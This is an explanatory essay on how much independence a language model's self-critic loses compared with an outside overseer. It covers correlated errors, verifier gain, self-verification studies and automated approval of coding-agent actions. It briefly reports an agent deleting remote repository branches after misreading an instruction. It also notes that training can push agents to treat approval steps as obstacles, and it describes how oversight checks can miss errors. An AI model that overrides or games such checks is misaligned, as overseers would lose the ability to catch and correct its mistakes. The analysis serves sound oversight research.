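# What independence is lost when a model internalises its own critic

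## Critics, overseers and what it means to internalise one

Language models make mistakes, and people who rely on their output need a way to catch them. A person, a different model or a program that runs tests can check the output from outside. A developer can also prompt or train the model to judge its own work. The model then has an internalised critic, and the main question is how much of an outside critic's ability to catch errors this critic keeps.

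*Models should verify each other*, a set of UT Austin course slides, gives an example involving a coding agent, which is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. A service used by several companies caches recent results under the user's number alone, so user 7 at company A and user 7 at company B get the same entry, and data leaks between the companies. The agent's user asks for a fix. The agent edits the file, adds a test and runs the test suite. All the tests pass, and the agent reports that the fix is correct.

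Suppose the patch is incomplete. It adds the company's name wherever the service reads or writes an entry, but a clean-up routine still looks for entries by user number, so it no longer finds the ones it should delete. The agent considered reading and writing when it wrote both the patch and the test. If someone asks it to check its work, it may well go over the same two operations again.

A second model, given only the change and the surrounding code, has to work out where those entries turn up, and may find the clean-up routine in doing so. It may also make the same oversight if it was trained on much the same code. The test suite runs the program, and explanations can't change its result, but it covers only the cases someone wrote down, and the agent wrote the newest one. A person on the team might know something that isn't in the files, such as that one customer's contract forbids a shared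 cache, in which case the request itself was wrong and even a perfect patch would not have helped.

The generator is the agent that produces the answer or action. It can be a model or a role that a model plays. A critic is anything that judges the generator's output with a score, a verdict or a written objection. A verifier is a critic that judges whether an output is correct. An external overseer is a critic outside the generator that has its own standard and some power over what happens next. An internalised critic runs on the same weights as the generator.

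### Weights, context and training

A language model is a large network of connected units, and its weights, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, are the strengths of the connections. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed until someone trains the model again. The context is the text available to the model at a given moment, including its instructions, the conversation so far, files it has opened, the results of commands and often its own earlier reasoning. One set of weights can serve thousands of conversations at once, each with its own context. So a "fresh" reviewer of the cache patch may be the same model that wrote it, without the conversation in which it did so.

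Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A program can often score mathematics or code. No such program exists for helpfulness or good conduct, so developers commonly train a reward model, a network that learns from human judgments to predict which outputs people would prefer, and use its predictions as the score. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another model or a group of models.

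Feedback can therefore act in a model's context or in its weights. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that use written feedback, follows a coding agent through both. While it works on a problem, the agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, criticises its own patch and revises it. All of that happens in the context, and unless something stores it, the next task starts without it. If developers later fine-tune on the successful and failed attempts, the lesson goes into the weights and affects everything the model does from then on. Developers can remove prompted self-criticism by deleting the prompt, but trained self-criticism is much harder to remove because the same training also changed the generator.

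### Routes to an internalised critic

The simplest way to internalise a critic doesn't change the model's weights. The developer prompts the model to look over its answer, list the faults and write a better one.

Developers can also have the model criticise and rewrite its own answers using a list of written principles. They then fine-tune it on the rewritten answers, so that it learns to produce similar answers without first drafting and revising them. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known version of this method.

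Another approach trains the generator to reproduce a verifier's judgments. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the generator writes a mathematical proof and then analyses it, using the same format and marking rules as a separate verifier. Part of the reward depends on how closely the generator's own score matches the verifier's. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that learns to judge its own attempts as a side task. When its progress at generating answers stalls, training switches for a while to having the model evaluate what it has just produced.

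To distil a debate, developers have several models, or several copies of one model, argue over a question and correct each other. They then train a single model on the result, hoping it will reach the corrected answer without the debate.

Finally, developers can use a model's own scores as its reward. The model writes several answers and grades them, and training pushes it towards those it graded highly. This doesn't have to involve anything outside the model, whereas in the proof-writing case a separate verifier grades the generator's work throughout training, and the generator has to work without it only afterwards.

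A critic can be internalised even when it looks like a separate reviewer. OpenAI runs an automatic reviewer on the code that its coding agent, Codex, writes. The reviewer is trained specifically for the job, can search the whole repository and run code, and comments on changes much as a colleague would. But *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the two as one underlying model with different tasks. The reviewer is therefore internalised by the definition above, although it is surely more independent than a model asked "are you sure?" at the end of its own conversation.

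### What an external overseer supplies

Most obviously, the overseer detects errors that the generator missed. It also brings a standard for correct or acceptable output that did not come from the generator. And it has authority, so its objection can block the output or force a correction. The code-hosting site GitHub built this authority into its software. According to GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI*, when the company introduced the pull request in 2008 (a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the main code), the merge button stayed disabled until another developer approved.

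Finding problems and deciding what to do about them are often separate jobs. The review agents in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* search a change for bugs, rank them and post comments, but only a person can approve the change. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) has more power. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage. When it requests an action outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or denies the request, and repeated denials stop the run. Automated approval of this kind is now common. In August 2026 Anthropic began to switch its coding agent to a mode in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, takes over most approvals from the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*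 (2026) describes the change for individual and team plans.

An internalised critic can detect errors and apply a standard, but it has no authority of its own. A model that finds a fault in its own patch can still submit it. To prevent this, the developer has to add a rule in the surrounding software, such as rejecting any patch the model rated below seven out of ten, and that rule is only as reliable as the model's rating.

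### Four kinds of independence

"Independent" covers several properties, some of which reviewers in other fields distinguished long ago. The accountants' code of ethics, as described in the International Federation of Accountants' *Exploring the IESBA Code* (2022), lists self-review and self-interest as different threats to a professional's judgment. An accountant with nothing to gain can still be a poor judge of books he or she kept. For software, the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) distinguished three kinds of independence. Technically independent reviewers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerially independent reviewers choose what to examine and answer to a different organisation. Financially independent reviewers have a budget that the developers do not control.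 A slightly different division works better for language models, and the cache patch can illustrate it.

A critic has independent errors if its misses are no more likely where the generator errs than elsewhere. Suppose a reviewer sees only the patch, gains nothing if the patch passes and works from acceptance rules that a person wrote, but runs on the same weights as the patch's author. Those weights carry a habit of treating user numbers as unique across a whole system. The reviewer may be excellent on most code, but it will still tend to pass the clean-up routine because the habit that produced the mistake also hides it. The National Research Council had the same concern about tools. It wanted reviewers to have their own tools, or at least to run extra checks on shared ones, so that a common tool would not mask an error.

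Suppose instead that the reviewer is another company's model, with quite different blind spots, but the agent's whole conversation is pasted into its context. The reviewer reads there that the leak comes from reading and writing, so that is what it checks. It has lost its independent view, which requires a critic to judge without seeing the generator's conversation, reasoning or apparent authorship. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the approval check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action. A follow-up question in the agent's own conversation withholds nothing, and *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judge their own patches more leniently there than in a new context.

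A critic has an independent incentive if it gains nothing when the generator's work passes. Suppose the other company's model has a clean view of the patch and a fixed set of rules, but its training rewarded it each time a task closed. An objection to the clean-up routine keeps the task open, so training will have made objections rarer, including sound ones. ("Incentive" here refers only to what training reinforces, whether or not the model wants anything.) OpenAI's case for a separate approval agent rests partly on this point. The working agent is trained to finish the user's task, and Trębacz and colleagues argue that this creates pressure to treat an approval step as one more obstacle, whereas the reviewing agent only has to decide whether the action should run.

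The remaining property is an independent standard, which means that the generator's training does not change what counts as correct or good. A reviewer can have its own blind spots, a clean view and no stake in the outcome, yet still lack this property. For example, it might be instructed to pass any patch that satisfies the repository's tests, when the agent writes those tests. If further training nudges the agent towards narrower tests, the standard drops even though the reviewer still follows its instructions. The problem is worse when the same weights write the answers and score them for reward. As *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out, the reward can then rise because the answers improved or because the scoring became more lenient, and nothing in ordinary training favours better answers over lenient scoring. A separate verifier with frozen weights cannot become more lenient in this way, but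 a generator may still learn to exploit the verifier's existing mistakes.

Shared weights threaten all four properties, but to different degrees. Giving the critic a new context immediately restores most of its independent view, but does not fix a blind spot in the weights.

### Why developers internalise critics anyway

The National Research Council's shuttle committee called the arrangement closest to self-review "embedded" verification. The reviewers work beside the developers, share their checklists and report to the same managers. The committee judged that, strictly speaking, this arrangement has none of the committee's three kinds of independence, and that whatever independence remains comes from the reviewers' own diligence and integrity. It also noted that embedded reviewers give feedback sooner, and that the Air Force had found that the further a review team was from daily development,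 the longer its findings took to arrive.

For language models, the most obvious motive is money. The thorough multi-agent review that Anthropic sells costs $15 to $25 per change on average and takes about 20 minutes. Asking the agent a question at the end of its own conversation costs far less, because the system can reuse the computation it has already done on the earlier text. Khullar and colleagues mention this saving as a temptation. Checking a change can also take less work than writing one. A model may have to search widely to produce a correct change, but Trębacz and colleagues observe that it usually needs only a few well-aimed guesses and tests to show that a change is wrong.

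Human judgment is also scarce. Training that grades each step of a model's reasoning needs people to mark the steps, and Tayal and colleagues describe how the expense has pushed developers towards automatic labels and AI judges. In everyday use, attention is scarce. Anthropic reports that code output per engineer at the company grew by 200% in a year, and that reviewers skimmed many changes that needed a close reading. It also reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests, and it attributes some of those approvals to fatigue. An internalised critic often replaces a tired person or no check at all, and it compares better with those than with an ideal overseer.

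Timing also matters, because review after the fact works for a patch that waits in a queue, but a command that permanently deletes something has to be checked before it runs. Anthropic lists among its internal incidents an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after it misread an instruction. A model that is already running can check its own output in time, before the command takes effect or a user sees the answer.

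A critic inside the conversation can also see the generator's reasoning and everything it has read. An outside critic has to reconstruct that context or judge without it. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the approval check in Claude Code cannot determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it, because the designers withhold both the agent's prose and the results of its commands. Anthropic accepts this limitation because an attacker's hidden instructions would also enter through those results.

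## How shared errors lower the number of mistakes a critic catches

Developers can test a critic by planting mistakes across many tasks and counting how many it misses. The critic may miss a far larger share of a generator's real mistakes, because those cluster on certain tasks and the critic may be weak on the same ones.

Suppose a generator attempts 1,000 tasks, 900 easy and 100 hard. On an easy task it errs with probability 0.02, and the critic passes a wrong answer with probability 0.05. On a hard task the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7.

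| Tasks | Number | Generator's errors | Critic's miss probability | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 18 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 100 | 60 | 0.7 | 42 |
| All | 1,000 | 78 | 0.115 on average | 42.9 |

The generator errs on 7.8% of all tasks, and the critic's average miss probability is 11.5%. About 43 errors per 1,000 tasks go undetected, compared with the roughly 9 predicted by multiplying these two rates. The critic catches 45% of the errors the generator actually makes, whereas a test with mistakes planted evenly across tasks would measure a catch rate of 88.5%.

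More generally, let e(x) be the probability that the generator errs on task x, and m(x) the probability that the critic then passes the wrong answer. An error gets through on that task with probability e(x) × m(x), and the average over all tasks is

mean(e × m) = mean(e) × mean(m) + Cov(e, m).

The last term, the covariance, is the average of (e(x) − mean(e)) × (m(x) − mean(m)). It is positive when the generator's errors and the critic's misses tend to fall on the same tasks, and here it accounts for 34 of the 43 undetected errors. It would be negative for a critic with the same average miss probability but with m = 0.05 on the hard tasks and about 0.12 on the easy ones. That critic would let through only about 5 errors.

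### Programs written independently

The formula comes from research on software reliability. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each output, so each version acts as a check on the others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how often the versions should fail together. If θ(x) is the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x, two programmers picked at random both fail on it with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, this equals the square of the mean of θ plus its variance, which is the covariance formula with e and m equal.

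Separately written programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard, because only then is the variance of θ zero. Otherwise they tend to fail on the same inputs, even if no programmer copied another. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails on 26% of tosses, rather than the 25% expected of independent coins.

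That difference grows with the number of programs voting. In one of their hypothetical populations, a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A vote among five programs lowers the failure rate by a factor of about 100, but if failures were independent, the factor would be more than 100,000. On any input where most programmers go wrong, adding voters makes a wrong result more likely.

Even a different model or a person doesn't necessarily make independent errors, because some tasks are hard for everyone. Shared weights add to any covariance the tasks already produce. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended the theory to programs developed by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty, and showed that using different methods makes simultaneous failures less likely.

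Knight and Leveson describe the best-known experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it. The program uses radar data and fifteen geometric conditions to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

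Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 joint failures if the programs had failed independently.

Some students made the same mistake in their programs. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson consider is that compilers and tests had already removed the faults unique to one program. If so, then as earlier checks remove more of a language model's slips, a larger proportion of the remaining errors should be ones the next critic shares.

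The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and all solved the same problem. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that voting may improve reliability less than would be expected if the programs failed independently.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common fault was in the check for whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs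 computed the circle that runs through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. This fault appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several agents.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group of three on 419, which suggests that the vote removed mistakes only one program made and left the shared ones. On 224 contest-style problems, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that a vote among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, and 27% when one model wrote all three. Failures coincided even more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where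 a reviewer would most want a second opinion.

### What a missed error costs

A critic's false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it passes, already includes the covariance if it is measured on the generator's own errors. In the 1,000-task example, the rate is 55%, not 11.5%. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) introduces verifier gain, a measure of a verifier's usefulness that depends on this rate. Verifier gain is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the generator's accuracy without the verifier.

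Suppose a generator gives 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, and a verifier accepts 95% of the right ones, or 665. If its false acceptance rate is 60%, it also accepts 180 wrong answers, so 79% of the 845 accepted answers are correct, a gain of about 9 percentage points over the generator's 70%. If the rate falls to 20%, it accepts only 60 wrong answers, 92% of the accepted answers are correct, and the gain is about 22 points. The verifier's own accuracy would be a poor measure of this gain, because a verifier that accepts everything is right 70% of the time and has a gain of zero.

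The covariance can be expressed in the same terms. If the critic in the 1,000-task example accepts all 922 right answers, its gain is 3.4 points with 43 undetected errors. The gain would be 6.8 points with the 9 undetected errors that independence predicts.

Lu and colleagues interpret verifier gain as the most a developer could achieve by resampling until the verifier accepts an answer. Strictly, that holds only for one problem at a time. Filtering alone can leave many hard tasks without an accepted answer, whereas repeated resampling eventually yields one for each of them, and more than half of the accepted answers on hard tasks are wrong. In the 1,000-task example, resampling would gain 2.6 points. The measure still works well for comparisons. When Lu and colleagues ran the procedure with real models, the predicted and actual improvements matched more closely with ten attempts per problem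 than with three. The gains were smallest when models verified their own answers.

### Measuring whether two models err together

A rougher way to judge a possible critic is to have it answer the same questions as the generator and compare their mistakes. Counting how often both are right or both are wrong isn't enough, because accurate models agree often even when their errors are unrelated. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% by chance.

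Error consistency, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, take from earlier work by Geirhos and colleagues, corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models actually agree on 90% of questions, the result is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. They are then both wrong on 5% of questions, five times the chance rate. The numerator is twice the covariance between the two models' errors.

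But error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when the answers differ. If the generator wrongly picks option B and the critic would have picked C, the critic has a reason to object, although its own answer is also wrong. Goel and colleagues therefore propose Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, which keeps the form of the equation but changes what counts as agreement. For each multiple-choice question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities the two models give each option and adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The chance term assumes that an independent model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options.

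With four options and fully confident models, chance agreement in the example falls to 81.3%. CAPA is 0.46 if the models choose the same wrong option every time they are both wrong, and 0.20 if they always choose different ones. Error consistency is 0.44 in both cases. The probabilities matter for close calls, because two models that lean 51 to 49 in opposite directions give different answers even though their probabilities hardly differ.

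Neither measure is taken while the models are checking each other's work, so a low score is only a hint that one would make a good critic for the other. Different wrong answers can also have a common cause. For one programming problem, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 patterns of failure among 34 partly correct programs, and most came from the same faulty approach. A critic with that misconception might reject a bad program and then recommend an equally bad one.

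### Whether repeated self-critique adds evidence

A developer might try to make up for a weak critic by running it several times. Suppose the critic for the generator with 70% accuracy passes every right answer and 60% of wrong ones. One approval raises the probability that an answer is right from 70% to about 80%. Five approvals would raise it to about 97% if they were independent.

*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, argues that self-critique doesn't accumulate like this. To see why, suppose that each verdict depends on whether the answer looks right to this particular model, plus some luck. All right answers look right to it, and so do half of the wrong ones. The critic passes everything that looks right and a fifth of the rest, so it again passes 60% of wrong answers. An answer that passes five times almost certainly looks right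 to the model. But only 82% of the answers that look right are right, so further passes can't raise the probability that the answer is right above 82%.

Brilliant's general version uses mutual information, written I, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let T be whether the answer is correct, G the answer itself, A₁ to Aₖ the verdicts of k rounds of critique, and Z a hidden variable that represents the blind spots shared by generator and critic. Brilliant assumes that for anyone who knows G and Z, the verdicts hold no further information about T. It follows that

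I(T; A₁, …, Aₖ | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G).

By the assumption, the verdicts and Z together hold as much information about T as Z does alone. The verdicts alone can't hold more than the two together, so they can't hold more than Z. Repetition can therefore average out random variation in the critic's verdicts, as it did in the rise from 80% to 82%, but after that it adds nothing, however large k becomes.

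How much this proves about real models depends on Z, and Brilliant acknowledges the difficulty. The ceiling may not be low, because Z might hold a lot of information about correctness. If researchers can choose Z after seeing the results, some Z will fit any critic and the inequality rules nothing out. To avoid this, they would have to specify the blind spots in advance, perhaps as a fixed list of error types, and then measure them. Brilliant does not claim that any deployed model meets the conditions. Even without those measurements, the argument is a useful warning against treating each approval as independent evidence, but it doesn't show that self-critique is weak.

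The more serious problem is that the critic reads the task as well as the answer, so it could redo the task and compare the results. The assumption rules out any benefit from doing so. A related theorem in *The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026), about copies of one model that debate by exchanging text, has the same limitation. If each round depends only on the round before, information about the original evidence can't increase on average. This bound no longer applies once the copies go back to the evidence.

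### When checking is easier than producing

Rereading the task can help the critic even though it provides no information the generator lacked, because mutual information doesn't measure the work needed to reach a conclusion. For example, the number 8,051 determines its prime factors, so stating them adds no information in the information-theoretic sense. Finding 83 and 97 still takes a search, but checking them takes only one multiplication. A model that proposed 83 × 93 could catch its mistake by checking only the last digit.

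The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* describes the hypothesis behind self-correction as the idea that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made this measurable with the generation-verification gap, which is how much more often a model selects a right answer from its samples than produces one in a single try. They weight each sampled answer by the verifier's score, then subtract the expected performance without the weights from the expected performance with them. If 40% of a model's attempts are right, and 55% of those it keeps after grading are right, the gap is 15 points.

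A positive gap means that the model's verdicts contain usable information about correctness, which is enough to answer Brilliant. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) expect such gaps in mathematics, games and tasks with a definite goal, where finding a solution may take long exploration but checking it may not. But a model that misremembers the year of a treaty has no way to check the year that takes less work than recalling it. Song and colleagues, who tested base models from 2024 and earlier, found that most could not improve themselves on information retrieval. They also found that the gap shrank to zero after a few rounds of training on answers the models had selected themselves.

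The gap is also an average, so it can hide the same covariance. A model may check well on the tasks it mostly gets right and badly on the ones where it needs a critic. Whether a check catches a given error depends on whether it relies on the belief that caused the error. If the developer asks the coding agent five times whether its cache patch is correct, every answer relies on its habit of treating user numbers as unique, and Brilliant's ceiling is a fair description. If the developer instead has the agent list every line that looks up an entry by user number and compare each with the new format, the clean-up routine will be on the list. The agent has the same weights and files, but this check can work even if the agent still treats user numbers as unique.

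## Checking by the same model, the same family and other families

If shared weights hide errors, a model should catch fewer of its own mistakes than of another model's. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 open-weight models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which answered questions from nine benchmarks and then judged one another's answers. Three benchmarks were generated puzzles: Sudoku, matrix multiplication and 3SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Two tested mathematics, one at primary-school level and the other with problems from AIME, an American competition for strong school students. The other four tested common sense, science and social science.

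The study groups the pairings by whether a model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family (such as a larger Llama 3), or those of models from other families. The verifier always worked in a new context and was instructed to act as a teacher marking a student's answer. It was never told when an answer was its own, so apparent authorship can't explain the results.

Verifier gain, the improvement from keeping only accepted answers, was smallest when models judged themselves, slightly larger within a family and largest across families. Models that answered more accurately also judged more accurately, but they did not gain more from judging themselves. They accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and their own family than weaker models did, and a slightly smaller share from other families. The verifiers' overall accuracy hides this because most of a strong model's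 answers are right.

Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' written solutions were. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, both within and across families. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose.

The study uses "family" loosely. Its DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its own R1 model, so some "cross-family" pairs have a common ancestor. The study also counts the versions of a model before and after post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant) as two families. Treating such closely related models as different families probably made the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

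### What reasoning training changes

Many Qwen models are available both with and without post-training, which allows a more direct comparison. Post-training improved the answers of the Qwen2.5 models by 8.2% on average and those of the Qwen3 models by 35.4%. It also made both groups reject fewer of their own right answers but accept more of their wrong ones, and their gain from self-verification fell. Their gain from verifying other families' answers rose, especially for Qwen3. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed models through training and likewise found that getting better at answering a task did not make them correspondingly better at verifying their own answers.

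Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check themselves while solving. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one such phrase appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the two families that benefited somewhat from self-verification.

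This explanation also depends on shared errors. Take the generator from the previous section, which is right 70% of the time. Half of its wrong answers look right to it, and its critic passes all of those, a fifth of the other wrong answers and every right one. A first check raises the accuracy of accepted answers from 70% to 79.5%. If the model ran that check while solving, a second check raises accuracy only to 81.8%. The same critic now passes 87% of wrong answers, up from 60%, because most of the remaining errors look right to it. An outside critic that passes every right answer and a random 60% of wrong ones would raise accuracy to 86.6%.

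So the rise in false acceptance doesn't have to mean that training made models partial to their own work. A small gain from self-checking also doesn't mean that it is useless, since the generator's accuracy may already include the benefit of the first check. The result fits the claim that a second check by the same model isn't independent of the first, but it can't show how much independence the model lost by checking itself in the first place.

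The evidence for the explanation is also fairly thin. It comes from comparing four families that differ in many other ways, and no one suppressed the checking to see whether the gain came back. A model can write "wait" without checking anything, or check often but badly. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, a 2026 study of ten agents that work through a computer's command line, found that they tried to verify a finished attempt 99.5% of the time. When a check reported an error, it was right in about 93% of cases, but many wrong attempts still passed.

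### Own errors and hard errors

Another problem with comparing the groups is that a strong model judging other families judges answers from many weaker generators, whereas a strong model judging itself judges only a strong generator's answers. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. It adds 36 percentage points to the accuracy of a generator that is right 40% of the time, but less than 8 points to that of one that is right 90% of the time, which has only 10 points left to gain. Some of the advantage that strong models show across families must come from this difference between generators rather than from independence.

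False acceptance rates don't have this ceiling, but they depend on how hard the errors are to spot. On *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of very hard, open-ended mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own answers than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers, so Gemini's errors may be harder to spot, whether or not it has a blind spot for its own work. All three models found errors most easily in the answers of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, and Claude could not find the errors of the stronger two.

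To isolate the effect of a model judging its own errors, researchers have to allow for how lenient each verifier is and how hard each generator's errors are to detect. Jin, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Verification Mirage* (2026) with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Every model judged wrong answers from all six, in a new context and without knowing which model had written them. The researchers then estimated how much more likely a verifier was to accept an error if it had made that error itself.

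All six favoured their own errors. Their odds of accepting an error (the number accepted for each one rejected) were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was their own as when it was another model's. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept between 78% and 93% of comparable errors of its own.

The same study suggests why. When Jin and colleagues had a model answer the question again without seeing the wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. A model that would repeat a mistake is unlikely to flag it, so the effect can occur even if the model doesn't recognise or prefer its own writing.

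This is better evidence for shared errors than the comparison of families, but it comes from weak verifiers doing an unusually hard kind of task. Their verdicts were wrong almost half the time, and they accepted 71% of wrong answers. In a separate comparison, the false acceptance rate was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones. The effect could be considerably larger or smaller for a large model checking code.

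### When the outside critic is weaker

A critic needs skill as well as independence. In the previous section's example of 1,000 tasks, the generator made 78 errors and a critic with the same weak spots let 43 of them through. A completely independent critic that misses 60% of errors on every task would let through 47.

Jain, in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, compared a model's own judgment with outside verifiers' on 86 AIME problems. GPT-5.4-mini attempted each problem eight times and then chose one of its answers. At least one attempt was right on 54.7% of the problems, but the model chose a right answer on only 41.9%. Jain calculates that it recovered 36% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought, which implies that a single attempt succeeds about 35% of the time. The model's judgment therefore added around 7 points, and perfect selection would have added another 13.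 The other generator, Gemini-3.5-flash, recovered 43% of the possible improvement.

A stronger verifier from another family improved on self-selection by 3.5 points, or three problems, and a weaker one did worse by 2.3 points, or two problems. Even if the stronger verifier changed the outcome on only three problems, always for the better, three changes would all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time. The study also reports that the shortfall grows with capability, but bases this on only two generators.

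The shortfall also appears in a larger sample. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write twelve solutions to each of 674 olympiad problems and score them. At least one solution was right on 79.1% of the problems, and the model chose a right one on 62.2%. Taking its most common answer would have been right on 65.4%.

Work by Song and colleagues also supports the finding about weaker verifiers. They varied the generator and the verifier separately within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. Improvement was larger with a more capable verifier and smaller with a more capable generator, whose errors were harder to detect. Small models checking large ones sometimes brought no improvement. This matters most to a developer with a leading model, who may have no outside verifier of equal ability and so have to choose between a capable critic with the same blind spots and a less capable one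 with different blind spots.

### Different models with similar mistakes

Even a capable model from another company may share many of the generator's errors. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. They also gave the models multiple-choice versions of the questions and measured each judge's similarity to each model it judged using CAPA, their measure of overlap in mistakes. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, with 51% right against 41%.

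Some of this correlation is legitimate, because an accurate model both resembles an accurate judge and deserves a high score. After controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged, Goel and colleagues found correlations between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. These are clearly smaller than 0.84, but significant for all nine judges. The study can't show that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its capability.

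Similarity affects training as well as judging. When a larger model trained on a smaller model's labels, it improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

Goel and colleagues then divided 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. The more accurate the models, the more their mistakes overlapped, so replacing both generator and critic with more accurate models may make them less independent of each other.

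*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong, and reached much the same conclusion. On HELM, a benchmark collection with results for 71 models, they did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they chose at random among the three wrong options. For 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

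Sharing a developer explains only a little of the agreement between models' errors. In the Hugging Face data, two models of average accuracy with different developers and different architectures gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions both got wrong. Having the same developer added about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture added about 8. More accurate models agreed more often.

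Kim and colleagues also worked out what would happen if a developer used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. The judge would overrate models less accurate than itself, because it would mark shared mistakes as correct, and it would overrate those from its own company the most. It would underrate more accurate models, because it would mark their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

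### Whether the overlap depends on the baseline

How much of this overlap is excessive depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that both studies use baselines that ignore how hard each question is. Difficulty alone can make models fail together, as it can with the independently written programs. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both this paper and the one with Kim.

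Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two datasets using a method from educational testing. They estimated each model's ability and each item's difficulty, then looked for agreement between models that these didn't explain. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models in the HELM data it became slightly negative.

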